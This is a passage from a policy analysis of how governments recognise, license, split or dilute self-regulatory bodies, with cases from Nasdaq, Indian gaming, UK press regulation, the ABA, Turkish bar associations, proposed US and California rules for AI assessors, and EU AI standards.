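Supervision can also correct a self-regulator that has become too close to its members. In the 1990s economists noticed that, for many stocks, Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor, a dealers' association that ran Nasdaq and was supposed to police the dealers, had done little about it. After an investigation, the SEC censured the association in 1996 for failing to enforce its rules. The association agreed to put more people from outside the industry on its board and spend an extra $100 million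 on enforcement over five years. Its independence from the government had cost investors money, and they gained when the SEC reduced that independence.

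## What happens when a body needs official recognition for its work to count?

A body that needs official recognition can lose most of its influence without it, even if it keeps its staff, members and rules, because nobody has to take account of work that lacks official status. Officials can withhold recognition, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. This power is broader than the SEC's power to approve FINRA's rules, because officials judge the whole body rather than one rule at a time.

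India's government withheld recognition from every gaming body that applied. Britain offered its press regulators recognition on conditions that most newspapers refused. The Trump administration is trying to withdraw recognition from the American Bar Association's law-school accreditor. A bill in Congress would make AI assessors depend on a federal licence and give them fewer safeguards than the law-school accreditor has.

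### Withheld: India's online gaming bodies

In April 2023, India's IT ministry amended its rules for online platforms to cover games played for money. Companies could offer such a game only if a self-regulatory body designated by the ministry had verified it. Each body had to be a nonprofit that represented the gaming industry but operated independently of its members. Its board had to include experts in fields such as mental health and child protection.

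The All India Gaming Federation applied, and the E-Gaming Federation and the Federation of Indian Fantasy Sports made a joint bid. The ministry designated nobody. According to press reports in early 2024, officials thought the applicants were too close to the gaming companies.

That was a reasonable worry, since the companies paying for these bodies earned more when people played more. But the ministry could have told the applicants what to change, or named independent directors itself. The rules also made it easy to do nothing. Companies' main duties would normally begin three months after the ministry had designated three bodies, so without designations the system never started and companies kept offering unverified games.

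Parliament ended the scheme in August 2025 by banning online games played for money, whether they involved skill or chance. Ministers cited addiction, suicides and fraud. Dream11, the largest fantasy-sports company, stopped its paid contests within days, and the groups that had hoped to become regulators had no games left to verify. The ministry had never designated a self-regulatory body, so it is unknown whether one would have reduced those harms.

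### Conditional: press regulation in the United Kingdom

After journalists at the *News of the World* were caught hacking phones, the British government asked a judge, Brian Leveson, to examine the conduct of the press. In 2012 he recommended that newspapers keep regulating themselves, but that an independent body check whether their regulator met minimum standards.

Ministers set up this system in 2013 through a Royal Charter, a formal grant by the monarch on the government's advice. The charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which excludes serving politicians and editors. When a regulator applies for recognition, the panel checks whether it meets 29 criteria, including an independent board, the power to direct corrections, and cheap arbitration for people who would otherwise sue. The panel doesn't handle complaints about articles.

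Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to give publishers a financial reason to join a recognized regulator. The loser of an English lawsuit usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher outside a recognized regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs even if it won. If such a newspaper and a claimant each spent £100,000 on a libel case, the newspaper could have won and still had to pay £200,000 in costs. A publisher that belonged to a recognized regulator would normally not have had to pay a claimant's costs even if it lost.

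Most national newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014 and refused to seek recognition. They saw any officially backed test as a step towards political control. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined no outside regulator. IMPRESS, a smaller rival whose members are mostly local and online publishers, won recognition in October 2016. Much of its money came from a charity linked to the family of Max Mosley, a motor-racing executive who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. Britain's recognized regulator therefore had almost no national newspapers as members.

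Section 40 could take effect only if a minister signed an order, and no minister did. The government announced in 2018 that it would not bring the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

The Charter was much harder to change. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each House of Parliament and the unanimous agreement of the panel's board. These requirements kept later governments from rewriting the criteria, but they did not protect section 40, which ministers could ignore and an ordinary majority could repeal. Ministers and Parliament removed most of the reason to seek recognition without changing the Charter. An AI body with well-protected criteria would have the same weakness if the benefit of recognition came from a separate law.

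Supporters of section 40 argued that people without money could not otherwise challenge a newspaper. That was a serious problem, but making a newspaper pay for defending a true story was a poor remedy, and it would have hurt small publishers most. It also made the recognition system look like a threat, although the panel had no say over what anyone published.

### Withdrawn: the American Bar Association

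The American Bar Association (ABA) is a private association of lawyers. Its accrediting council has been the federally recognized accreditor of US law schools since 1952, according to The Daily Record's *Trump administration moves to end attorney group’s law school oversight* (2026). Because the Education Department recognizes the council, its approval counts towards eligibility for federal student aid. State courts separately decide who may become a lawyer, and most have required a degree from a school the ABA approved.

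President Trump signed an executive order in April 2025 telling the education secretary to consider suspending or ending the council's recognition. In the order, he objected to diversity requirements that the council had already frozen. On August 21, 2026, department staff recommended denying the council's application to renew its recognition. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department takes first step to strip ABA of accreditation authority*, they found that the council failed more than two dozen criteria. They also found that it was not independent enough of the ABA.

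The council voted that same day to cut or abolish several diversity rules. The ABA's policymaking body had voted earlier in the month to keep the main one, so the council was overruling its parent organization. That weakens the staff's claim that the ABA controls the council, but it also shows the council moving towards what the government wanted while its recognition was at stake.

One good reason to want an accreditor that working lawyers do not control is that they could use it to make entry to their profession more expensive. In a related case, the Justice Department sued the ABA in 1995, alleging that law professors had used accreditation to raise their own pay, and the ABA settled. The department returned to the cost of teaching in October 2026, when its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, warned the council that it could face an antitrust investigation over a rule requiring full-time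 faculty to teach nearly all first-year classes. The council voted to drop the rule a month later, according to Higher Ed Dive's *ABA accreditation arm moves to nix full-time faculty standard for first-year classes*. It had proposed changes before Woodward's letter, so the warning was probably not the only cause.

Officials have also been open about their political objections. A White House spokesperson called the ABA a "snooty" group of "leftist lawyers". David Barker, the assistant secretary for postsecondary education, complained that accreditors without competition put "their own ideologies" into their work.

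The council has still had a fairly full procedure. The criteria were public, the staff gave long written reasons, and the council answered them before a federal advisory panel. Law360's *Fed. Panel At Standstill Over ABA Law School Accreditor Role* reported that the panel deadlocked on September 23, and Law360's *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA Accreditation Issue* reported that it declined to make a recommendation the next day. A senior department official decides, and the council can appeal to the education secretary and then go to court. The appeal to the secretary may not help much, because the president's order told the same secretary to consider ending recognition. *ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026) reported that the decision was still pending on December 3.

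Good procedure is therefore weaker evidence against political pressure than it first appears, because an agency with dozens of criteria can find something wrong with almost any accreditor. How the agency treats similar bodies is better evidence. In October 2026 the department found that the Council on Occupational Education, which accredits career schools, failed 21 criteria. According to Duane Morris' *Department Of Education Tightens Oversight Of Three Large Accrediting Agencies* (2026), the accreditor kept its recognition and got 12 months to comply, but could not accept new schools in the meantime. If the department denies the ABA's council the same chance, it should have to explain why. A lack of independence might be a good enough reason, if the evidence supports it.

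The council told the advisory panel that only five law schools rely on it for access to federal student aid. Blake reports that recognition has a wider effect, because veterans can use their education benefits only at law schools with a federally recognized accreditor. Higher education groups warn that if the council lost its recognition, veterans could not use those benefits at any law school.

The states matter more to the council. In January 2026 the Texas Supreme Court ended its rule that aspiring lawyers must normally have a degree from an ABA-approved school, and later that month Florida's highest court stopped relying on the ABA as sole accreditor. The Texas court said graduates of schools that already had ABA approval would remain eligible, so little changed immediately. But a federal finding against the council would give other states a reason to follow Texas and Florida.

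The Education Department has also made it easier to replace an accreditor. A rule it published on October 30, 2026, will let a new accreditor apply for recognition without first having two years of accrediting decisions. Duane Morris' *Competition, Quality And Control* (2026) notes that Congress did not order the change and that parts of it may exceed the secretary's authority. More competition could lower costs for schools, but schools could also choose the least demanding accreditor.

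The ABA's role in vetting judges had much less protection. Its committee has rated candidates for the federal courts since 1953, but no statute gave it that job. In May 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told the ABA that the Justice Department would stop asking nominees to give the ABA access to their confidential disciplinary records, and that nominees would not answer its questionnaires or sit for its interviews. The committee can still publish ratings, but with less information. Earlier Republican administrations had also reduced its role. The ABA had no right to the role that the government needed to revoke, so it could not appeal.

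Courts offer some protection when officials punish a body for what it says. In May 2025, a federal judge stopped the Justice Department from cancelling American Bar Association (ABA) grants for training lawyers who help victims of domestic violence. He found that the ABA would probably prove that the cancellation was retaliation for protected speech. Retaliation is harder to prove when an agency can cite a long list of the body's technical failings.

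### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal for AI assessors is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It would require AI developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization if, over the previous three years, they had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to two House committees on July 23, 2026.

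The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards kept catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. An assessor can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but weighing that danger against cheaper software or faster medical research is a political judgment. An official who expected huge benefits from AI could accept almost any safeguards as adequate.

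That official would be a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, chosen by the commerce secretary without a Senate vote. The June draft had given the job to CAISI. The under secretary would have 180 days to write licensing rules, after taking public comments. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications. The under secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

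The under secretary would have to revoke a licence on any of six grounds:

- The assessor's plan was misleading or inaccurate.
- The assessor departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- It lost its independence from the industry.
- Models it had verified did not keep risk acceptable.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- It broke its other duties under the law.

An assessor could defend itself against the ground about unsafe models by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is sensible because it rewards assessors for reporting bad news. But the under secretary would still have to judge which risks had been acceptable.

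An assessor that lost its licence would lose all the legally required work from the largest developers, along with its immunity for future assessments. The bill would protect a licensed assessor from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An assessor that followed its legal duties and the under secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Informal advice from the under secretary would therefore carry legal weight, and a cautious assessor would follow even advice it disagreed with.

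The bill gives developers much better protection against the government than it gives assessors. If the commerce secretary suspended a model in an emergency, its developer could have a hearing within weeks, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also challenge a final order in court. An assessor that lost its licence would have no hearing or appeal under the bill.

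General administrative law would fill some of this gap. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins revocation proceedings, and courts can review the final decision. But an agency may skip the warning if public safety requires it, and an official could easily make that claim about AI. The act also requires agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time. An applicant could sue over a long delay but might run out of money first.

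The bill also repeats a weakness of India's gaming rules. Developers would have up to a year to retain an assessor, starting when the under secretary had licensed one with room for a new client. An administration could therefore keep the duty from ever starting by licensing nobody. Large developers would still need an annual audit by a third party, which would not need a licence, but the audit would check only whether they followed their own safety framework, not whether the framework was good enough.

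Meanwhile, the bill would stop states from filling the gap. It would bar them from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning outside audits, transparency or incident reports about catastrophic risk, even before the first licence is issued. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

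### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

California's governor signed two laws about AI assessors on September 9, 2026. Both give powers to the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints. The laws would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because they regulate assessors and place no new duties on developers.

Under an early version of SB 813, which the law firm Pillsbury described in 2025, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. A later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission for AI standards. The final law includes neither the defence nor the commission.

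The version the governor signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. A company may pay its assessor a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. No developer has to hire a designated assessor. A court may treat an audit under the agency's standards as relevant evidence, but not as proof that a developer acted safely.

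The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must cover false statements, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity and similar failures, as well as any conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an assessor's integrity, objectivity or competence. That phrase could apply to real misconduct or to an unpopular report. The law does not create an appeal, but the agency could add one, and an assessor could ask a state court to review the decision.

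Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law on AI must be registered from 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must describe their methods and name the standards they use. They may not audit their own work or assign to an audit anyone who was responsible for the system at the client within the past year. The final law also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

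Registration gives officials little power to exclude an auditor at the start, because the law doesn't require the agency to judge an applicant's plan. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the law, but it must first give written reasons and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates.

| | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
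|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status? | Under secretary of commerce | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for assessors of the largest developers | No | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law, from 2029 |
| Main criteria | Independence from the AI industry; an adequate plan | Expertise; independence from the company assessed | Disclosure of methods; rules on independence and competence |
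| Who can take it away? | Under secretary | The agency, under procedures it must write | The agency; the accountancy board investigates accountants |
| Protection for the assessor in the text | None | None | Written notice and a chance to fix or contest |

### Political control and captured assessors

The strongest reason to license assessors is that the companies they judge pay them. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. A federal commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Under the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies choose their own auditors, which leaves the conflict in place.

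Official recognition did not prevent those failures, and it may have made them worse. For decades, SEC staff decided without formal criteria which agencies' ratings counted under financial rules. By the end of 2002, only three agencies were recognized. Investors relied on the ratings partly because regulators did. A licensed AI assessor with poor methods could likewise do more harm than an unlicensed one, because the public would trust its reports more.

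A licence can offset the pressure from clients or add to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor earns $20 million a year from each of three developers. It thinks a harsh report carries a 30% chance of losing the client, for an expected loss of $6 million. If officials also dislike harsh reports, a 10% chance of losing its licence, and with it all $60 million, doubles the expected loss to $12 million. If officials punish lenient reports instead, the same 10% chance gives a lenient report an expected loss of $6 million too, which cancels out the client's influence. Whether licensing makes the assessor more honest depends on what officials want, which can change after an election.

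The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of this problem. An assessor would have to prove that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence, and stay independent to keep it. Congress's audit office would report on that independence every year. The bill does not test whether assessors are independent of the government. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment of one developer at any time, for example to check a fix or after an incident. This power would be useful after a real accident, but an administration could also use it against a company it disliked.

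Under SB 813, by contrast, no developer needs to hire an assessor, so California officials have little to threaten assessors with. Developers can also avoid strict assessors, which gives assessors who want clients a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 prevents some obvious conflicts of interest but lets auditors enter the market without a test of competence.

Licensing is probably worth the political risk when an assessor's opinion can affect whether a dangerous model stays in use, because an unqualified assessor could do serious damage. But the FRONTIER Act should give assessors at least the notice and chance to respond that AB 1405 gives auditors, and set a deadline for deciding applications. Those steps would slow a hostile administration but might not stop it. The ABA's council still had its recognition more than 19 months after the president's order, but by then it had voted to drop rules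 the administration opposed.

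## How can a government change whom an industry body represents?

A government can help some of a body's members set up a rival, reduce the body's votes in a larger organization, or recognize one body as the industry's only representative and control who leads it. In each case the body may keep its staff and rules, but officials can more easily ignore or steer what its leaders say. In 2020, Turkey passed a law that used the first two methods against its largest bar associations. The law cut Istanbul's share of the votes in the national lawyers' union from about 26% to about 4%, but a critic of the law still won the union's next election.

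### Pluralism and corporatism

Officials find it hard to ignore a body that speaks for a whole profession. If a country's only bar association opposes a bill, the justice minister cannot easily claim that lawyers support it, and has no other lawyers' group to negotiate with. If there are five associations and one likes the bill, the minister can publicly cite that association's support.

In *Still the Century of Corporatism?* (1974), the political scientist Philippe Schmitter described two opposite ways of organizing this kind of representation. Under pluralism, any number of associations compete for members, who join by choice. Under corporatism, the state recognizes a small number of associations and gives each one a monopoly on representing its own category of people or firms. In return, each association accepts some state control over its choice of leaders and the demands it makes.

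| | Pluralism | Corporatism |
|---|---|---|
| Number of associations | No fixed number, often several per category | Few, with one per category |
| Membership | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Relations between associations | They compete | They do not compete |
| Role of the state | Does not license, fund or control them | Licenses or recognizes them, and sometimes creates them |
| Choice of leaders and demands | The association decides | The association accepts some controls |

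Schmitter presented corporatism as an ideal type that real countries would match only in part. He distinguished two kinds by how an association gets its monopoly on representing a group. In societal corporatism, the association wins the monopoly itself, for example by absorbing its rivals, and officials recognize it because they have little choice. His examples included Sweden and Switzerland. In state corporatism, the government grants the monopoly, as in Portugal and Spain at the time.

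A monopoly that a government granted to an association can look identical on paper to one that the association won for itself. The two are likely to differ most in a serious dispute, because the government can more easily take back a monopoly it granted.

### Turkey's bar associations before 2020

Turkey's bar associations had a largely corporatist structure. There were 80, with no more than one in any province. Lawyers in private practice had to join the bar where they worked, while lawyers employed by public bodies could choose whether to join. The bars license lawyers, discipline them and run legal aid. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *The Reform of Bar Associations in Turkey* (2020), they also documented cases of torture and enforced disappearance after the attempted coup of July 2016.

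The Union of Turkish Bar Associations represents the profession nationally. Delegates from the bars elect its president, and the union distributes legal aid money to the bars. Whoever controls the union therefore has some influence even over bars that voted for someone else.

Turkey's parliament created the national union of bar associations in 1969 and gave it some of the Justice Ministry's powers. Kasım Akbaş (2020), in *The Rule of Law in Turkey*, argues that this made the profession more independent but was also meant to reduce the influence of large local bars such as Istanbul's. After the 1982 constitution, the union's leaders even needed the ministry's permission to travel abroad. The union regained much of its independence in 2001. Akbaş is a legal scholar and a critic of the government, which removed him from his university post after he signed a letter calling for peace.

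In September 2019, 52 of the 80 bars boycotted a ceremony at the presidential palace to open the judicial year, saying that the president should not host an event for judges. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan responded by suggesting he was ready to change the rules for bars. Twelve bars, including the three largest, also considered the union's president, Metin Feyzioğlu, too close to the government and asked for a special assembly to elect a replacement. The union refused, a court suspended the refusal in March 2020, and a higher court reversed the suspension on April 23.

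The next day, the head of the state's Religious Affairs Directorate said in a sermon that homosexuality brought disease. The Ankara Bar accused him of inciting hatred, and prosecutors opened an investigation into the bar's leaders. In May, Erdoğan cited the bar's statement as another reason to change the law.

The governing party's bill reached parliament on June 30. Bar presidents marched to Ankara to oppose it, and police stopped them at the entrance to the city. Parliament passed the law on July 11, and it took effect on July 15.

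### Splitting the large bars

Resmî Gazete's *Avukatlık Kanunu ile Bazı Kanunlarda Değişiklik Yapılmasına Dair Kanun* (2020) lets any 2,000 lawyers in a province with more than 5,000 found another bar. The founders give the union a petition with 2,000 signatures and the names of four organizers, who have six months to hold a founding assembly. If the new bar's membership falls below 2,000 and does not recover within six months, the union dissolves it and takes its remaining assets.

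Only Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir had more than 5,000 registered lawyers at the time. However, the law counts public-sector lawyers towards both thresholds, even if they have never joined a bar. Akbaş expected this to bring Antalya and Bursa past 5,000, and he worried that the government would press its own lawyers to join the new bars. A rival bar that could not attract 2,000 private lawyers might then reach that number with government lawyers.

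The law gave lawyers in the largest cities a choice of official bars, though private lawyers must still belong to one. Where a province has several bars, each has equal representation in the office that organizes legal aid, and they take equal turns on public bodies such as consumer arbitration panels. A new bar with 2,000 members would have as much say on these bodies as an old one with 44,000, although the legal aid office must still treat individual lawyers equally when it assigns cases.

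The International Commission of Jurists predicted that whenever a critical bar reported an abuse, a rival would publish a statement contradicting it, and the public would dismiss the argument as politics. It also feared that judges would guess a lawyer's political views from the name of the lawyer's bar, and that members of a pro-government bar would find it easier to become judges or prosecutors. The Commission opposed the law and made these predictions before it passed, but a rival could plausibly weaken an established body in these ways without taking many of its members.

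### Diluting their votes

Each bar used to send its president and two elected delegates to the union's general assembly, plus one more delegate for every 300 members above the first 100. It now sends its president and three elected delegates, plus one more for every 5,000 members.

Istanbul had 46,052 members at the end of 2019. Under the old formula, it had 156 votes: one for its president, two for its basic delegates, and 153 for the complete groups of 300 among its members above the first 100. Under the new formula, it has 13 votes, including nine for its complete groups of 5,000.

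Istanbul's share of the votes also depends on the size of the assembly. The new formula gives 80 bars four votes each, or 320, and the three largest bars another 13 between them. That makes a total of 333, of which Istanbul has 3.9%. The old total depended on the exact size of every bar, but it was about 600, with 240 basic votes and roughly 360 for additional members, and Istanbul had about 26%. These totals leave out the union's current and former presidents, who also have votes.

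| Bar | Share of lawyers | Votes before | Share before | Votes after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 36.1% | 156 | About 26% | 13 | 3.9% |
| Ankara | 13.8% | 61 | About 10% | 7 | 2.1% |
| Izmir | 7.5% | 34 | About 6% | 5 | 1.5% |
| The other 77 | 42.6% | About 350 | About 58% | 308 | 92.5% |

The smallest bars gained the most. Tunceli, which had 42 lawyers, went from three votes to four. It now has one vote for every 10.5 lawyers, while Istanbul has one for every 3,542. The old formula also favoured small bars, but much less, with one vote for every 14 lawyers in Tunceli and every 295 in Istanbul.

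Splitting and dilution also reinforce each other. If 2,000 lawyers left the Istanbul Bar to form their own, the new bar would eventually have four votes and the old one, with 44,052 members, would have 12. The old bar would have 22 times as many members but only three times as many votes.

In theory, the government's critics could have used the same rule. Istanbul's lawyers could have split into 23 bars of about 2,000 members each, with 92 votes in total instead of 13. But that would have broken up the institution they were trying to defend, and it would have been hard to get 23 separate bars to act together.

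The law also made it harder to replace the union's leaders early. It raised the number of bars needed to call a special assembly from 10 to 25 and banned elections at such assemblies. The twelve bars that wanted to remove Feyzioğlu could no longer have done so through a special assembly.

### Did the government have a good case?

Cahit Özkan, a member of parliament from Turkey's governing party, said the bar associations no longer worked properly because the number of lawyers had grown 13-fold since the previous law, according to a Reuters report in Proto Thema's *Turkish parliament passes disputed bar associations law* (2020). The government also argued that more bars would make the system more democratic, and that the existing bars in large cities did not represent their members and dominated the union.

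The complaint about representation had some merit. Lawyers in the large bars vote from lists, and organized groups tell their supporters which names to mark. Akbaş, who opposed the law, estimated that a group with about 30% support could usually take control of a bar. If such a group won all of Istanbul's elected delegates, fewer than a third of the city's voters could control about a quarter of the union's votes.

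The claim that large bar associations dominated the union was weaker. Those of Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir had 57% of the country's lawyers but only about 42% of the votes, so they were already underrepresented before the change cut their share of the votes to 7.5%.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, accepted in its *Opinion on the July 2020 amendments to the attorneyship Law of 1969* (2020) that the old system might have needed reform. It suggested two alternatives to the amendments. Parliament could have divided the large bars into smaller ones by district, so that lawyers did not sort themselves by political opinion. It could also have made each bar elect its delegates in proportion to each group's votes. Under the second option, a group with 30% support in Istanbul would have won about 46 of the 155 elected delegates.

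Proportional elections would have answered the government's best argument without taking any votes from Istanbul. Instead, the law reduced the number of delegates and still let the winning group take all of them, which is strong evidence that better representation was not its main purpose. The process is further evidence of this. The government did not consult the bars, and 78 of the 80 signed a statement opposing the bill. Parliament passed it three months before elections in the bars and five months before the union was due to choose its president.

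The Venice Commission also warned that rival bars in the same city could apply different disciplinary standards, and that only lawyers in large cities would have a choice of bar. It could not see how the new system would improve the services that lawyers or their clients received.

Members of parliament challenged the law, but Turkey's Constitutional Court, the Anayasa Mahkemesi (2020), upheld it on October 1. Four judges dissented on the rules for founding rival bars and five on the delegate formula. Before the law passed, the International Commission of Jurists had argued that the formula conflicted with the court's earlier rulings, which required fair representation in professional bodies.

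The majority defended the ban on elections at special assemblies by arguing that the union's leaders could work better without the constant threat of an election. That is a reasonable argument for fixed terms in general, but in this case the ban also protected a president whom a dozen bars had just tried to remove.

### Why the government's critics still won

The union held its election in 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Turkish Minute reported that Erinç Sağkan, the head of the Ankara Bar and an outspoken critic of the new law, won with votes from 181 of the 348 delegates, while Feyzioğlu received 156.

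Based on 2019 membership figures, the three largest bars had only 25 votes between them. Even if Sağkan won all of those, he still needed more than 150 others, mostly from the smaller bars that the law had strengthened. Opponents of the law had expected those smaller bars to be friendlier to the government, but almost all of the smaller bars had objected to the law. Diluting a critic's votes helps a government only if those who gain votes agree with the government.

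But the new formula probably made the result closer. Under the old formula, the three largest bars would have had about 250 votes, most of them probably for Sağkan. Under the new one, Feyzioğlu would have finished ahead if 13 of Sağkan's delegates had voted for him instead.

The conflict between the state and the bars continued after the law passed. Prosecutors had already investigated the leaders of the Ankara and Diyarbakır bars before then, and in 2025 the executive board of the Istanbul Bar faced proceedings in a criminal court. Twelve organizations, including Amnesty International and the Law Society of England and Wales, submitted the Turkey Human Rights Litigation Support Project's *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) in that case. The Istanbul Bar had lost most of its votes in the union five years earlier, but the authorities evidently still cared what its leaders did.

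### Granting one body a monopoly

A government can also do the opposite of what Turkey did and give one body the sole right to represent an industry, but that body may then use its position against the government. Each Turkish bar had a monopoly in its province and a steady supply of members, but those members elected their own leaders, who used the bar's position to criticize the state. A monopoly therefore gives a government much more control if it can also influence who leads the body and what the body may ask for.

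In the corporatist systems that Schmitter studied most closely, governments co-opted association leaders and took up issues before the associations could press them. These governments also used intimidation and, at times, physical repression. Schmitter described an even more tightly controlled system, based on the Soviet Union, which he called monist. In that system, a single party creates, funds and licenses the associations, which represent their members mainly within the party.

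However, a body close to the state may have more influence over policy than an independent one. Schmitter quoted the writer Roland Huntford, who said that Swedish associations had "a prescriptive right to speak for their segments of the population" and influenced the government without going through parliament. Huntford's account is more credible because he was a critic of this system, which he described in a book called *The New Totalitarians*.

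Officials can show a draft rule to an industry body they trust, and its experts can point out a mistake before the government has publicly committed to the rule. An outside critic usually sees the draft only after publication, when changing it would embarrass ministers. A body that never criticizes the government in public could therefore change more rules than one that often does.

This influence is hard to measure because the conversations are private and both sides have reason to exaggerate how well they went. A body might also win many small technical changes because it never raises a larger objection. For example, if a government lets an AI association improve the wording of a safety test but not question whether the test should be compulsory, a list of accepted amendments would make the association look more powerful than it is.

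Schmitter's distinction between the two kinds of corporatism helps explain how much bargaining power an association has. An association with its own members, money and expertise can bargain with officials, who lose something if it stops cooperating. One that the state created may have influence only while officials want its advice. Turkey's bar associations drew strength from both the state and their members. Parliament had granted their legal monopoly and needed only 15 days to end it in the largest cities, but their support among lawyers helped Sağkan win the presidency of the national bar union under rules that put the largest bars at a disadvantage.

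### Applying the three methods to AI

The Frontier Model Forum operates in a pluralist system, so it has no legal monopoly on representation for a government to take away.

Officials could still weaken the Forum by encouraging a rival. Suppose the Forum recommended a month of outside testing before companies released any model that could help with cyberattacks. A second association, made up of companies that build products on other firms' models, might say a week was enough. An administration that wanted faster releases could then say the industry was divided and choose the shorter period.

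A rival body may reflect a real disagreement within the industry, and smaller firms have already objected to an American body led by three laboratories. If companies founded the rival on their own and pay for it themselves, it probably represents a real difference of interest. A rival made up mostly of companies that depend on government contracts, the nearest equivalent to Turkey's public-sector lawyers, would be weaker evidence of what the industry thinks.

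Dilution would be easier to defend in AI than in the legal profession, because AI has no obvious unit to count. Lawyers are individuals, so a formula that gives one of them hundreds of times the voting power of another looks unfair. AI companies range from start-ups with five employees to some of the largest firms in the world. In a hypothetical national AI safety council with six frontier developers and 54 smaller firms, the six would have 10% of the votes if each firm had one vote, but might have 95% if votes were proportional to revenue.

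Both formulas are defensible. The first gives a say to firms that would have to follow the rules, and the second gives more weight to those that build the most capable models. A government could therefore choose whichever produced the result it wanted and call it fair. But the Turkish election suggests that this plan could fail. Smaller firms might well vote for strict tests that applied only to their largest competitors.

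Officials can also change who takes part in a decision without changing how any body votes internally. The European Commission did this when it narrowed the role of ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, in European standard-setting.

An administration's most tempting offer to the Forum would be to make it the only channel through which frontier developers discussed safety with the government. The Forum's staff would probably see proposals earlier, and its members would have a stronger reason to stay. But start-ups that could not meet its membership criteria would lose their own access to officials. And if the Forum published a finding that embarrassed the administration, officials could end the arrangement and go back to dealing with each company separately.

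The American securities industry avoids part of this problem by separating regulation from representation. FINRA regulates brokers, and voluntary trade associations lobby for them, so the SEC's power over FINRA's rules does not give it control over what brokers tell Congress. An AI industry with a single body for both jobs would not have that protection.

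## Who controls the European standards and codes for AI?

Private experts write the European standards for AI, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether following them has any legal effect. The Commission chooses which standards bodies to ask, sends officials to their meetings, and can write its own rules if the standards are late or inadequate. It also organized the drafting of a separate code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and it enforces the legal duties behind that code. But the Commission depends on the experts too. In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI, largely because a private committee had not finished its work.

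### How a private standard gains legal effect

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For example, a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act does not specify how to measure accuracy. As in other EU product law since 1985, legislators set the essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognized European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

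The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 from two of the three recognized bodies, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards organizations. It replaced that request with an updated one in 2025, after the Act had passed. The work covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A standards body may refuse a request from the Commission.

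JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards. The two bodies set it up in June 2021, and experts apply to join through their national standards body, according to the European Commission. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 outside organizations, including trade unions and equality bodies, that can comment on drafts. Each draft then goes out for public comment, and the national standards bodies vote on it.

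A finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission assesses it and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Regulators must then presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*.

The first AI standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, which covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to develop, test and monitor its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a company that sells recruitment software in the EU follows the standard, a regulator that doubts its procedures has to show what is wrong with them. Otherwise, the company has to prove that its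 procedures are good enough. The standard is voluntary, but most companies will probably prefer to leave the burden of proof with the regulator.

EN 18286 covers only Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so it gives the recruitment company no presumption of conformity on accuracy or human oversight. JTC 21 is covering those in other standards.

### The Commission's influence on drafts

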